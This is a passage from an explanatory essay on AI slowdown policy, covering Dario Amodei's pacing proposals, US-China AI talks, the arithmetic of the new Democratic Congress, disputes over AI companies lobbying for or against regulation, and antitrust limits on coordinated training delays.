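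Neither proposal would stop development. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, asked him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to the post, he did not explain how the company would find that out and then stop.

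### What governments have done

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" during a visit to Ireland. He wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

Later that month, the US announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about advanced AI, according to Axios. Their next exchange was due by November. The talks don't appear to have produced a limit on training in either country. The channel could help contain an attack that crosses borders, but neither government would learn from it what the other's companies were training.

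China also has reason to distrust American proposals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. These aims can conflict, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves its rival's lead. China might still accept limits aimed at particular dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, because those dangers threaten China too.

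The Democrats won control of both chambers of the US Congress in the elections of 3 November (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). The following day, the Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), which used figures from the Associated Press and other news organisations, listed them with at least 228 of the 435 House seats and, counting allied independents, 54 of the 100 Senate seats. It listed 68 House races and two Senate races as undecided. The new Congress meets in January.

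These majorities are too small to pass a slowdown over a president's veto. An override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators, even if they won both undecided Senate races. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats before a bill could reach Trump.

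Without Trump's agreement, the new majority can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to pass a bill that overrides state laws. It can also attach AI rules to a bill he badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, though he could still veto it. Trump accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord, so Congress may have a better chance of making audits compulsory than of limiting training.

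Some Democrats want to go well beyond pacing and ban superintelligence. After Amodei's announcement, Representative Casar promoted a bill he and Senator Sanders had proposed to do so, writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also cites safety experts who think Amodei's proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. A ban would need as many votes as a law that slows development, and would probably attract fewer Republicans.

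### Asking for rules and resisting them

Critics accuse AI companies of publicly asking for rules while privately fighting them, or of seeking rules that protect their own position. In 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the law's revenue threshold spared start-ups. The article also mentions reports that OpenAI tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats.

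Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's new proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he thought companies that can afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The second objection is harder to answer, because a regulator that can block training could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing companies to appeal to a court would help prevent this.

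OpenAI's position has been hard to follow. Inc. Russia reported after the Hugging Face attack that the company opposed direct state regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to check them. In September, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Altman has also acknowledged that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

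The payoff tables support a partial defence of the companies. In the first example, both firms would earn more if a penalty made them both wait. But if the penalty applied only to A, A would wait, B would race, and A's profit would fall from 3 to 1. A firm can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down alone.

Fear of acting alone doesn't justify lobbying against a rule that would also bind a company's rivals. SB 53 applies to all the largest developers, so if OpenAI did threaten the law's supporters, that fear can't explain why. OpenAI could still have objected to the law's details, or preferred one national law to 50 different state laws, but then it should be able to say which rules it would accept.

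Anthropic's positions also seem to conflict. Amodei wrote on 30 November that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law. But according to Wiblin, the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating would override state disclosure rules. Either Anthropic has changed its mind, or disclosure is an important exception to "most areas", or Wiblin misdescribed the bill. The text that Anthropic supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of its position than Amodei's essays.

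### What one company can do

A company can delay its own training, withhold a model and move staff to safety work without anyone else's agreement. These steps make the most sense when the company's own systems are the danger, as they were at OpenAI in 2026. A company can also make it easier for rivals to wait by giving evaluators access, publishing measures of its progress and announcing a delay when it begins. Anthropic announced its delay only at the end of November, so for several weeks its competitors could not match it.

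Rivals have to agree on common thresholds and, if they delay training, on the date it can start. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which is why Amodei thinks some coordination needs government support. Altman said companies could begin coordinating without a legal exemption. He is probably right about publishing standards and using outside auditors, but an agreement to delay training would be much riskier legally.

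Only a government can penalise a company that refuses to take part, and only Congress can require every American developer to wait 90 days. But American law can't bind Chinese developers, which limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Amodei estimates that the alignment research he wants needs an extra year or two, and that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore need China's agreement, or export controls strong enough to slow China too, unless Americans were willing to lose the lead.
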